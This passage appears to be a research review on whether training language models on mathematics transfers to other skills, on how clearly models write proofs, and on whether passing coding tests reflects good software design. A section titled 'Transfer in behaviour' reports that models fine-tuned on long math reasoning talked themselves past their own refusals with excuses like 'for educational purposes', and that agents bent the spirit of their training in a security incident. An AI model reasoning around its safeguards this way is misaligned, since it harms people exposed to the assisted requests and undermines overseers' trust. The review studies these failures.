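On IFEval, the divergence was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after fine-tuning on solutions without long reasoning. If the base model gave two tokens an equal chance, a divergence of 0.019, using natural logarithms, would correspond to a shift to about 60–40, and 0.283 to about 86–14.

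When asked to write a resignation email, the copy trained by reinforcement learning produced only 14 tokens that the base model ranked differently. The fine-tuned copy produced 158, including "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which are useful in a hard proof but not in this kind of email.

A measurement inside the network gives weaker support. Huan and colleagues tracked how far the vectors in each layer moved along two principal components. On mathematics, the average shift was 8.5 for the copy trained with reinforcement learning and 19.2 for the copy fine-tuned on long reasoning. On non-reasoning tasks, the shifts were almost equal, at 36.9 and 38.2, but the average scores were 53.2% and 21.1%. The size of the shift therefore can't explain the loss.

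*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) generalizes this account. It argues that, of the many models that could solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find those closest to the original in KL divergence, while fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far away. In the paper's experiments, divergence measured on the new task predicted how much a model forgot of its earlier tasks. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports an R² of 0.96 for this relationship, meaning that divergence accounts for 96% of the variation in forgetting.

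A model keeps its old skills after training on mathematics because it stays close to the original model, but that doesn't explain why it gets better at programming. For programming to improve, the training must strengthen habits that both subjects use, such as abandoning a failed approach.

### The amount and kind of training data

If the solutions contain such habits, a model should be able to learn them by imitation as well. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of training on mathematics and found that the benefit to other reasoning depends on the length of the reasoning in the training. After fine-tuning on short solutions, the open model Mistral-7B improved from 40.7% to 72.4% on school arithmetic but got worse on six of eight general reasoning tests. LIMO, a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned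 on 817 problems with long, self-checking solutions, improved by a relative 10.2% on GPQA and 11.8% on a logic test. Its answers in other subjects also became longer, so it had apparently learned to reason at length in general.

Huan and colleagues' survey also includes LIMO, and their results are compatible. LIMO has an index of 16.8 for other reasoning tasks and −6.7 for non-reasoning tasks. Fine-tuning on long solutions seems to help with tasks that need reasoning but do little good on other tasks.

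Continued pretraining, in which a model is trained on large amounts of mathematical text before any fine-tuning, does not always improve broader reasoning. Zhou and colleagues also tested two models trained this way. DeepSeekMath beat its predecessor on six of the eight general tests, but Rho-Math beat its predecessor on only four, and its GPQA score fell from 30.0% to 25.3%.

The two methods also use very different amounts of data. Huan and colleagues used the same problems for both, but the model trained with reinforcement learning made 16 attempts at each problem, while the fine-tuned model had one solution to copy. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested whether this explains the contrast. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and measured its average score on twelve general reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning with eight attempts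 per problem raised the average from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem did worse. Fine-tuning on about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, nearly matched it. With 138,000 solutions, including some that ended in wrong answers, fine-tuning did about as well as reinforcement learning.

Hou and colleagues think that a larger dataset helps because it contains rarer solution methods. A language model identified 138 methods in their data, most of them uncommon, and larger samples covered more of them. The source of the solutions also mattered. Fine-tuning on the best mixture beat reinforcement learning, but it still depended on reinforcement learning, because 90% of the solutions came from the copy that had already gone through it. The other 10% came from a stronger model.

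Answer format may inflate the contrast here too. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 10%, the base model got 9.2%, the copy trained by reinforcement learning 45.7%, and a copy fine-tuned on the stronger model's solutions 1.1%. Forgetting science would not by itself push a score so far below chance, so the 1.1% may partly reflect answers given in the wrong format. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which ten examples with corrupted content improved reasoning substantially, which also suggests that models can gain a lot by learning the form of an answer.

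*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that researchers may have stopped fine-tuning too early. Ren, Wang and colleagues first trained Qwen3-14B for one pass through 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions. As in earlier studies, mathematics improved a lot, other subjects improved little, and instruction-following got worse. When they trained for eight passes instead, scores in other subjects fell at first, while the answers grew very long, and later rose above their starting point as the answers became shorter. By the end, the model's scores had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% in programming, from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA and from 64.2% to 68.9% on IFEval. Huan and colleagues had trained for one and a half passes, so their fine-tuned copies may have been near the bottom of the dip.

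In the same study, the best evidence of what transfers came from Countdown, a toy game in which a player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. The game takes a lot of trial and error but hardly any mathematical knowledge. Fine-tuning on long solutions to it raised Qwen3-14B's AIME score from 14.7% to 41.7% and its programming score to 43.8%. It lowered the model's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas, from 64.2% to 61.3%. Searching, backtracking and checking are useful in programming and competition mathematics, but they don't help a model follow instructions of this kind.

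Fine-tuning doesn't always work, though. When Ren and colleagues trained on human solutions of mixed quality to the same problems, the programming score fell to 20.4%. They also found that fine-tuning scored higher than reinforcement learning on all five reasoning benchmarks when both used the same problems and number of updates, with mixed results on general abilities. They don't claim that fine-tuning is the better method, since the amounts of computation differed and reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) had also found that fine-tuning can match or beat reinforcement learning with appropriate data. These results contradict the idea that reinforcement learning transfers to other skills and fine-tuning doesn't.

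### Transfer between other subjects

Reinforcement learning doesn't always transfer either. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), 100 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics raised accuracy by 1.74 points on mathematics and lowered it by 0.31 points on other tasks. The gap widened with further training and levelled off after one pass through the data, at about 600 steps. This is the opposite of the recovery that Ren and colleagues saw with longer fine-tuning.

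The result also depends on which subject a model is trained on and which one it is tested on. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on logic puzzles raised a base model's score to 68.4% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, close to the 69.0% of a version that had already learned to follow instructions. The same kind of training had inconsistent effects on programming. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a model with three billion parameters trained on games and improved by 21.8% in algebra, even though it remained poor at the games themselves. That experiment partly rewarded the model for using the right answer format, so some of the gain may again come from how it presented its answers.

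*When Domains Interact* (2026) found much weaker transfer in the other direction. Training on logic brought accuracy on a logic test to about 97%, while training on mathematics or science left it at roughly 30%. On a separate puzzle test, only training on puzzles made much difference. The paper suggests that logic and puzzles are rare in pretraining text, so a model needs specific practice in them. If that is right, mathematics may benefit from other kinds of practice because the model has already gained so much mathematical knowledge in pretraining.

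*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts, with another model scoring the answers, improved mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics did. But when the reward came from checking whether answers were correct, open-ended responses soon stopped improving, whichever prompts were used. A model can therefore improve at mathematics through training that contains little of it, so improvement after mathematical training does not prove that the model learned any new mathematics.

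These experiments support a limited version of the general-ability explanation. Some habits of reasoning carry over from mathematics, most consistently to programming and science. The results also fit Godfrey Thomson's idea of many small abilities that different tasks share. The near-zero gains in instruction-following and the failure on logic are harder to reconcile with a single ability that improves every skill, and they favour the training-allocation explanation. None of the experiments compares architectures, so a transformer may still be able to learn the skills that did not improve.

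### From small models to the frontier

Nearly all these models have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and the researchers trained them on thousands of problems, far fewer than leading companies have available. Size matters within this range. When Ren and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models on identical data, the 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, the 8- and 4-billion models improved less, and the 1.7-billion model gained little or got worse on every benchmark. The smallest model copied the length of the solutions but did not get better at solving problems. Results from small models may therefore underestimate transfer in frontier models.

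There are also reasons to expect less transfer in frontier models. A frontier model has already learned to present answers and has trained on programming, science and instruction-following, so there are fewer easy gains left from training on mathematics. The base models in these experiments had none of that training. Many of them are also Qwen models, whose pretraining may have made them unusually responsive to training on mathematics. Experiments on small models can show that transfer is possible and which conditions affect it, but a percentage from a 14-billion-parameter model is not a sound basis for predicting the effect of further mathematics training on GPT-6 Astra.

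### Mathematics without special training

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) said that the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at that problem. If so, research-level mathematics doesn't require a specialist model, although a general-purpose model could still have done an enormous amount of mathematics in training, alongside everything else.

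Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a similar remark in September. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that the company could improve its models at mathematical research with more focus, but "we do not prioritize this direction" because automating AI research and alignment is more urgent. He doesn't say that OpenAI left mathematics out of training. In the same paragraph, he writes that current algorithms generally improve easily measured capabilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. That gives mathematics an advantage even in a company that doesn't favour it.

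OpenAI has also employed people to work specifically on mathematics. In a Scientific American interview about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a researcher named Wei said he belonged to a team called MathGen, which had wanted to make "a mad dash" for the competition. The interviewer also asked about the decision to use a general-purpose system, so OpenAI clearly had a dedicated mathematics team while using a general-purpose model.

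The company's later results are even more impressive but provide less evidence about transfer. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes solutions to long-open problems by an internal version of Astra, at a total cost of roughly $2,000 in tokens, but does not explain how the model was trained. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a newer model resolved one of the most famous questions about fluid motion. A group of about 10,000 agents produced the proof. OpenAI had redirected agents from other problems and passed useful findings between groups, so this was a large, deliberate effort on mathematics even if the model's training did not focus on it.

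According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that newer model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems by 21 September, at a pace that surprised the company's mathematicians. Their surprise is some evidence that nobody had planned the improvement as a mathematics project. The improvement could have come from transfer, more computation, or mathematical practice that was already a routine part of training. To separate these causes, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical frontier models, one without the mathematical tasks, and compare the results. None of OpenAI's statements describes such an experiment.

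### Transfer in behaviour

Training on mathematics can also change how a model behaves outside mathematics. Ren and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on long mathematical solutions complied with harmful requests much more often than before. The base models tended to refuse briefly, while the fine-tuned models would begin with a warning, give an excuse such as "for educational purposes" and then help. Such excuses appeared in 67.3% of responses, up from 6.3% before training. A model trained on the same problems and final solutions, but without the long reasoning, made them in 31.0%. Ren and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to look for a way around any obstacle and was treating its own refusal as one.

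Training in good behaviour also has problems with transfer. Pachocki describes two common approaches. The first rewards a model for following written principles while it works towards a goal. This usually works well, but it depends on which situations the training covers. In a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents respected a rule against manipulating people but violated the spirit of their training in other ways. The second approach uses texts that encourage a model to think like a well-behaved AI. Pachocki worries that later training on very hard objectives can teach the model to bend those thoughts to fit its goal, much as Ren and colleagues' models reasoned their way past a refusal.

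## Does mathematical skill predict clear long-form explanation?

Mathematical skill is a weak guide to how clearly a language model explains things. In October 2026 the First Proof project, a non-profit that tests AI on unpublished research problems, asked experts to grade the same proofs separately for correctness and exposition. The best system solved nine of the ten problems, but a third of its answers received negative average scores for exposition (First Proof, 2026). Since only one answer was wrong, at least two of the badly written proofs were correct.

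### What a long explanation demands

Answering a question with one checkable answer takes little writing skill. The monthly payment on a 25-year mortgage of $200,000 at 5% interest is $1,169, and a program can check that figure however the model reached it. A 3,000-word explanation of mortgages for a first-time buyer is much harder to check. The writer has to guess what the buyer already knows, and explain what "principal" means before using the word to show why early payments go mostly on interest. The writer also has to use each term consistently. If "rate" means the annual interest rate on the first page and the monthly rate on the fifth, readers who do their own calculations will get them wrong.

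The writer also has to leave out facts that don't help the reader. The bond market affects mortgage rates, for example, but its history won't help a buyer choose between two loans. Adding that history can make the explanation worse even if every sentence is true and the $1,169 payment is still correct.

Proofs and long explanations both need order and consistent definitions, so the two skills overlap. But the proof checker Lean will accept a correct proof that spells out every trivial step and doesn't give human readers the hint they need about which step contains the new idea.

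### How researchers measure it

Researchers can show expert readers two texts, hide who wrote them and ask which is better. But a preference doesn't show whether either text is good, and experts, who are seldom the intended audience, can't easily tell where a beginner would get lost. Readers may also recognize AI writing even when the author is hidden. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested software that detects AI-written mathematics and found that it flagged correct proofs as AI-written nearly as often as incorrect ones. Experienced referees may notice the same habits of style and rate the text lower or higher because of them.

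A rubric lists the points a good answer should make and gives marks for each. Graders agree more often when they use one, but rubrics reward coverage. An essay that makes all ten points on the list can still get ten out of ten even if they are in a confusing order and mixed with twenty irrelevant ones.

Language models can grade thousands of texts cheaply, but they tend to favour long answers, their own answers and the answer shown first. They can also be lenient. *QEDBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 gave university-level proofs average scores up to 0.18 higher than human experts did.

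Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, tried to correct for such biases. Their benchmark, ProofRank, uses 382 competition problems to compare how models write proofs. For some qualities, such as how easy an argument is to follow, a model judge reads two proofs and picks one. The probability that it picks model a's proof when that proof comes first is

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[β_a − β_b + γ]))

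Here β_a and β_b are the two models' strengths on the quality in question, and γ is the advantage of coming first. If γ is 0.2, the first of two equally good proofs wins 55% of the time. Petrov and colleagues convert each strength into a rating of 400β + 1200. With no advantage from position, a model rated 242 points above another should win about 65% of their comparisons.

The researchers measure conciseness differently, because a judge biased toward long answers would distort the score. A strong model shortens each proof as far as it can without changing the argument, and they divide the original word count by the new one. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has an average ratio of 3.5, so a typical 1,000-word proof from the model could lose about 700 words.

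Petrov and colleagues also compare two proofs only when both are correct. When they dropped this rule, the conciseness score of GPT-5.6 Sol, the most accurate model, fell by 375 points, while that of the much weaker Step-3.5-Flash rose by 303. A wrong proof is easy to keep short because it can leave out the difficult steps.

### Correct proofs that are hard to read

A proof written for people tests both mathematics and explanation. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), the systems worked without human help, and about 30 referees graded the solutions without knowing which system had produced them. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the range of correctness scores as −1 to 1, with 0.5 enough to pass.

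GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven problems for $36. The top system, ProofCouncil, is a harness that combines Astra with other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It solved nine for $1,888. ProofCouncil also gave adequate citations in seven of its ten solutions, compared with four for Astra. The extra computation and checking led to more correct proofs and better citations, but the writing was still often poor.

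In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Terence Tao writes that the spelling, grammar and formatting of AI proofs are close to flawless. But the text often covers trivial steps at length and treats the most original part too briefly, or even obscures it. It also tends to omit the overview that would help a reader decide whether the argument is worth reading. These are failures to select material and to anticipate what the reader needs.

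Tao adds that a proof can be too polished. Human authors leave signs of difficulty, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma (a smaller result proved on the way to the main one), and readers can tell from these where to slow down. If every step looks equally easy, the proof may be pleasant to read but hard to learn from. A grader who rewards smooth prose would miss this fault.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured some of these habits in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*. They had Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek geometry textbook, and compared the results with Thomas Heath's English translation. About 40% of the models' citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% of those in the human text. The models tended to argue from first principles where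 Euclid would use a theorem he had already proved.

The models also resembled each other more than they resembled Euclid. Li and colleagues measured the overlap between two proofs by dividing the number of sources both cite by the number at least one cites. The average was about 0.68 between AI runs and 0.37 between AI and human proofs. Part of the contrast with Euclid comes from the set-up, since the models had to list every source they used, while Heath's text often leaves basic assumptions unstated. Building from the foundations can also help a beginner, though an expert may find it tedious.

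The longest AI proofs are even harder to digest. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations is 166 pages long, and soon after its release Gamburd (2026) wrote in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that nobody had publicly said they had read it all. He contrasts it with earlier work on the same problem by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who also used AI. Buckmaster explained the main ideas of that work to Tao by telephone in half an hour. A proof produced with AI assistance can therefore still be comprehensible, at least when a mathematician who understands it can explain it.

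Mathematicians often rework AI-generated mathematics to make it clearer. In Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and solves Erdős's problems in his spare time, says that current AI systems are much better at mathematics than he is. He simplifies and generalizes their ideas, and says his versions are easier to read than ChatGPT's. If he is right, the systems' greater mathematical skill does not make them clearer writers than he is.

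Published AI proofs don't always show how well AI writes, because people sometimes help prepare them. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that people, with the model's help, prepared the manuscripts for the ten results OpenAI announced in August. OpenAI's October release covered 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer note in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 42% of them came with a complete Lean certificate, which helps a reader trust a proof but not understand it. After a quick look, the mathematician Henry Wilton thought the write-ups "vary wildly in quality" (Proofs and Prompts, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, 2026).

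Human mathematicians are not always good explainers either. Zibrowius (2026) argues in *Disgusted by AI?* that his profession has always valued a new proof above a beautiful exposition of an old one. If so, the research papers that models learn from were written mainly to establish results, and a model that imitates them will pick up some of their faults.

### Does the ranking on writing match the ranking on mathematics?

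The most accurate of ProofRank's 13 main models are often good on style too, but the style ranking soon stops matching the accuracy ranking. These are the results for seven of the 13. A higher rating means a shorter proof, less calculation or an argument that is easier to follow.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Conciseness | Little calculation | Easy to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.4 | 1944 | 1609 | 1256 |
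| GPT-5.4 | 86.3 | 1295 | 1566 | 1338 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.0 | 1973 | 1636 | 1306 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.7 | 165 | 1027 | 1169 |
| GLM-5 | 49.1 | 850 | 829 | 1182 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.9 | 1144 | 988 | 1266 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 29.3 | 1051 | 1414 | 1215 |

The rank correlation between accuracy and each of these three qualities is between 0.2 and 0.4, compared with Epoch AI's median of 0.73 for pairs of ordinary benchmarks. Accuracy correlates much more strongly, at 0.89, with the ability to solve a problem by a method the user requests, but a model can't do that without solving the problem.

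The low correlations are less conclusive than they look. With only 13 models, a measured correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7. A single company's style also has a large effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash are fairly accurate but extremely wordy, and leaving them out raises the correlation between accuracy and conciseness from 0.23 to 0.52. Petrov and colleagues also don't treat a shorter proof as necessarily better, since a novice may need the extra detail.

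Newer models can also be equally accurate but write very differently. Li and colleagues found no errors in Fable 5.1's or Astra's proofs of all of Euclid's propositions, but Fable's proofs averaged 702 words and Astra's 375, compared with 314 for Heath's. On the harder problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, Astra solved 3% of 68 open problems and four other AIs solved none, so the test provides no mathematical ranking of those four to compare with their writing.

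Outside mathematics, people don't always prefer the most capable model for writing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks but uses Claude Opus 5.5 for editing because he finds it "actively better". Opus 5.5 also still leads on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, two benchmarks on which a judge assesses finished work. However, Mowshowitz is only one writer, and the benchmarks cover more than prose. Anthropic's testers did find that Fable 5.2 communicates more clearly than earlier Fable models, so clarity and capability have risen together within that family.

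### An accurate course that nobody would enjoy

Mollick's reconstruction of Auden's literature course is a useful case because the facts were sound and the model had plenty of room to explain them. Mollick asked for a fun and engaging course that would teach people about poetry without punishing them. Fable 5.2 built a fifteen-week course website with tests. He called the result "a brutal slog through the most boring webpages".

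Before he saw the course, the model had critic agents review every word and fact-checking agents compare the claims with the sources. The fact-checking seems to have worked, but neither the critics nor the model directing them flagged the course as dull. Whether a reader will want to continue can't be checked against a source the way a date can.

The model also had trouble choosing which material to use. It had read Auden's published scholarship and annotated the poems with his comments. But when Mollick asked it to explain why a poem's rhythm or word choice mattered, it wrote confident interpretations without considering what Auden had said about them, even though the course was meant to recreate his teaching.

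Each fix took minutes once Mollick had pointed out the problem. The model could evidently produce something better, so its main difficulty was judging the draft as a reader would. A single project isn't enough to establish how common this is. A student preparing for an exam might also have liked the version with tests. An editor normally settles such questions before publication, as Mollick did here.

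### What training can change

If a model writes better after training that leaves its architecture unchanged, the architecture must already have been capable of the better writing. Training that fails to help does not prove that the architecture is at fault, because the data may have been poor or too scarce.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty and colleagues had expert writers and AI models imitate the styles of well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Readers then compared pairs of excerpts without knowing who had written them. When the models worked only from instructions and examples in the prompt, the 28 expert readers, who had graduate training in creative writing, preferred the excerpts by human writers.

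The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, and the experts' preference reversed in favour of the AI, both for fidelity to the author's style (an odds ratio of 8.16) and for quality of writing (1.87). An odds ratio of 1 means no preference, and higher numbers mean a stronger preference for the AI. College-educated general readers favoured it even more strongly, at 16.65 for style and 5.42 for quality, so the size of the result depends on who is judging.

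Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the reversal to the loss of recognizable AI habits, such as a high density of clichés. Fine-tuning changed those habits without changing the network's design, so the architecture had not caused them. This is strong evidence about style but weaker evidence about explanation, because a passage can sound like a great novelist's work without making anything clear.

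Research on length supports the same conclusion. In 2024, models that could read very long documents seldom wrote more than about 2,000 words. *LongWriter* (2024) traced the limit to fine-tuning data, which contained almost no long answers. Only about 0.1% of answers in such data were longer than 2,000 words, according to *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs* (2024). Once the LongWriter team added longer examples, their models could write between 10,000 and 20,000 words. The team thought the outputs stopped there mainly because fewer than 100 of the examples reached 20,000 words. When they trained a model further on preferences, human judges preferred the new version in 58% of comparisons, so training could improve the long texts as well as lengthen them.

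A later benchmark, *WritingBench* (2025), found that most models stopped at around 3,000 tokens. It attributed the longer answers from LongWriter and Qwen-Max to "architectural optimizations," but LongWriter's developers credit its training data.

A prompt alone can change a model's style. When Petrov and colleagues told models to write as briefly as possible, the median conciseness rating rose by 1,114 points, but median accuracy fell by 10.9 percentage points because the models often cut steps that the proof needed. A milder request raised the conciseness rating by 634 points and lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. The models could easily write less, but they were not reliable at deciding what to leave out.

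None of these experiments tests whether a model can organize a long explanation. A 450-word excerpt leaves little room for errors such as contradicting an earlier chapter or introducing a term too late. LongWriter's models could produce 15,000 words, but length and reader preference don't measure whether a newcomer to the subject could follow the argument to the end. So an architectural limit, such as one caused by writing from left to right, could still exist and appear only in long, structured texts.

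Researchers could test for an architectural limit by fine-tuning a network on many good explanations, with equally good and plentiful examples at 500 and 10,000 words. They would then measure how much readers learn from the network's explanations and from those of skilled human writers at each length. If the network did as well as the writers at 500 words but worse at 10,000, that would support the view that its architecture limits long-form explanation.

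## Does passing coding tests predict good software design?

Passing coding tests is a limited predictor of good software design. Tests check what a program does, while its design determines how easily people can read, extend and maintain it. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that maintainers of well-known software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that had passed a benchmark's tests. The models in that study were from 2024 and 2025. Newer models write more compact code but still struggle when a program's requirements keep changing.

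### Two programs that pass the same tests

Suppose an online shop sells books and mugs and adds 20% tax to every price. One version of its software multiplies the price by 1.2 in six places: the product page, the basket, the checkout, the invoice, the refund form and the monthly accounts. Another version does the multiplication in a single function, which all six places call. The tests check that a £10 book costs £12 in each place, and both versions pass.

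Then the government abolishes the tax on books but keeps it on mugs. In the second version, a developer changes one function so that it checks what the product is, while in the first, the same change has to be made six times. If each edit has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all six are right is only about 74%. If the developer forgets the refund form, the shop will refund £12 for a book that cost £10. The original tests could not have revealed the difference, because both versions behaved identically until the tax changed.

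The single function is better only if the tax rules change. It wouldn't help the shop let customers pay in instalments, and six copies would do no harm in a program that somebody planned to run once and delete. Good design therefore depends on a guess about the future, which makes it hard to test in advance.

### What maintainers reject

In open-source software, developers propose changes as pull requests. The project's maintainers review each one and either merge it into the program or ask for more work. When deciding, they consider things that tests miss.

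METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with human review on 18 tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests and judged none ready to merge, including four that had passed all the tests. One of the four did not do its main job correctly. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had errors in formatting or similar details, and two had other quality problems, such as long-winded or brittle code.

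METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix the four that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on a whole task. This is a rough estimate from a tiny sample, and METR's reviewers did not maintain the projects. Also, many of the faults were failures to follow a project's own rules, which is a different problem from repeating the same calculation in six places.

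The 2026 comparison was larger and used real maintainers. METR recruited four from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems with automatic tests. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores. Without it, the difference was 35 points.

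Some rejected patches did not solve the problem or broke another part of the program. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. The mix of these faults varied by model. Claude Opus 4 passed more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches, because many of the extra passes had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models. A single test score would hide these differences, and so would an index such as Epoch's SWE-ECI if it combined only such scores.

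METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review. METR also expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. The tasks were small, with human solutions changing about 17 lines on average, so the reviews are better evidence of the quality of short patches than of the structure of large programs.

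Tests can also reject good solutions. OpenAI points out that developers often write the tests in a pull request to check one particular solution, so an equally good alternative may fail. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one problem.

### Programs whose requirements change

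A test of cases like the tax example has to change the requirements after the model has chosen a design. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) does this with 36 problems and 196 rounds in total. An agent writes a program in the first round of each problem and extends its own code in each later round. It can't see the hidden tests or its earlier conversation. The instructions describe only what the program should do, so the agent decides how to structure the code.

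In one problem, an agent must build a tool that searches source code, at first only in Python files. Later rounds add other languages, searches by grammatical structure and automatic corrections. An agent that spread Python-specific rules throughout the program in the first round must rewrite much of it in the second, while one that kept those rules in a separate component can add another component for the new language.

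The benchmark has two measures of quality besides its tests. Verbosity is the share of lines that either match a list of wasteful patterns or duplicate other lines. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Orlanski and colleagues first give each function f a "mass":

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

SLOC is the number of lines of code. CC, or cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through a function and is roughly one more than the number of decisions it contains. Erosion is then

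erosion = total mass of functions with CC above 10 / total mass of all functions

In a program with one function of 100 lines and a complexity of 25, and ten functions of 25 lines and a complexity of 5, the large function has a mass of 25 × √100 = 250. Each small one has a mass of 5 × √25 = 25, which makes 250 for all ten, so erosion is 250/500, or 0.5. An agent could reduce this to zero by splitting the large function into pieces with a complexity of 10 or less, even if the pieces made no sense on their own. The measure is a warning sign and can't replace a reader's judgement.

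Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, and none passed every round of any problem. Erosion rose during 77% of the attempts. In one attempt, the main function of a program by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 in eight rounds. The function handled seven command-line options with seven copies of nearly the same code.

The table shows some scores from the paper and from the current leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*. "All tests" is the share of rounds in which a program passed both the new tests and those from earlier rounds. "New tests" is the share in which it passed the new tests, whether or not it passed the earlier ones. The last row gives the average for 473 open-source Python projects.

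| Model and effort setting | All tests (%) | New tests (%) | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 9.2 | 17.3 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8 | 28.1 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3 | 32.1 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3 | 31.6 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3 | 27.6 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3 | 29.6 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
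| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8 | 27.6 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Human projects | – | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

The low pass rates overstate how poor the designs are. A program fails a round if it gets a single obscure case wrong, and a mistake in the second round can make it fail every later one. On the core tests alone, which cover behaviour that the instructions state or show, Opus 5.5 at medium effort passed 74% of rounds.

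Most of the gap in erosion between agents' code and human projects must already exist in the agents' first version. Agents' erosion averaged 0.68 in the paper, twice the human figure, but it grew by only 0.026 a round, which would add less than 0.2 even over eight rounds. Repeated editing makes the code worse, but the agents also start with large, complicated functions.

Orlanski and colleagues then told the agents which bad habits to avoid. GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average, so its architecture had not prevented it from writing less tangled code. But code quality still declined from round to round with most models. An agent that begins each round with only the code has to work out its earlier design again, so limits on context and memory could contribute to this decline.

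The same experiment raises a doubt about erosion and verbosity as measures of design. With the extra instructions, GPT-5.5 wrote cleaner code, but the share of rounds in which it passed all the tests fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. If tangled code makes a program harder to extend, the cleaner code should have helped in later rounds. The instructions may have distracted the model from the task, or three to eight rounds may be too few for good design to help. Erosion and verbosity may also reflect what programmers dislike reading more than what makes a program hard to change.

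### What the Bun and Copilot rewrites show

Models look far more capable when they rewrite a large program that already works. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and after 11 days the new version passed the whole test suite, which makes more than a million individual checks. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 and thinks three engineers would have needed a year. He created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns it.

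The new version is in use. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, runs on Bun, and Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy.

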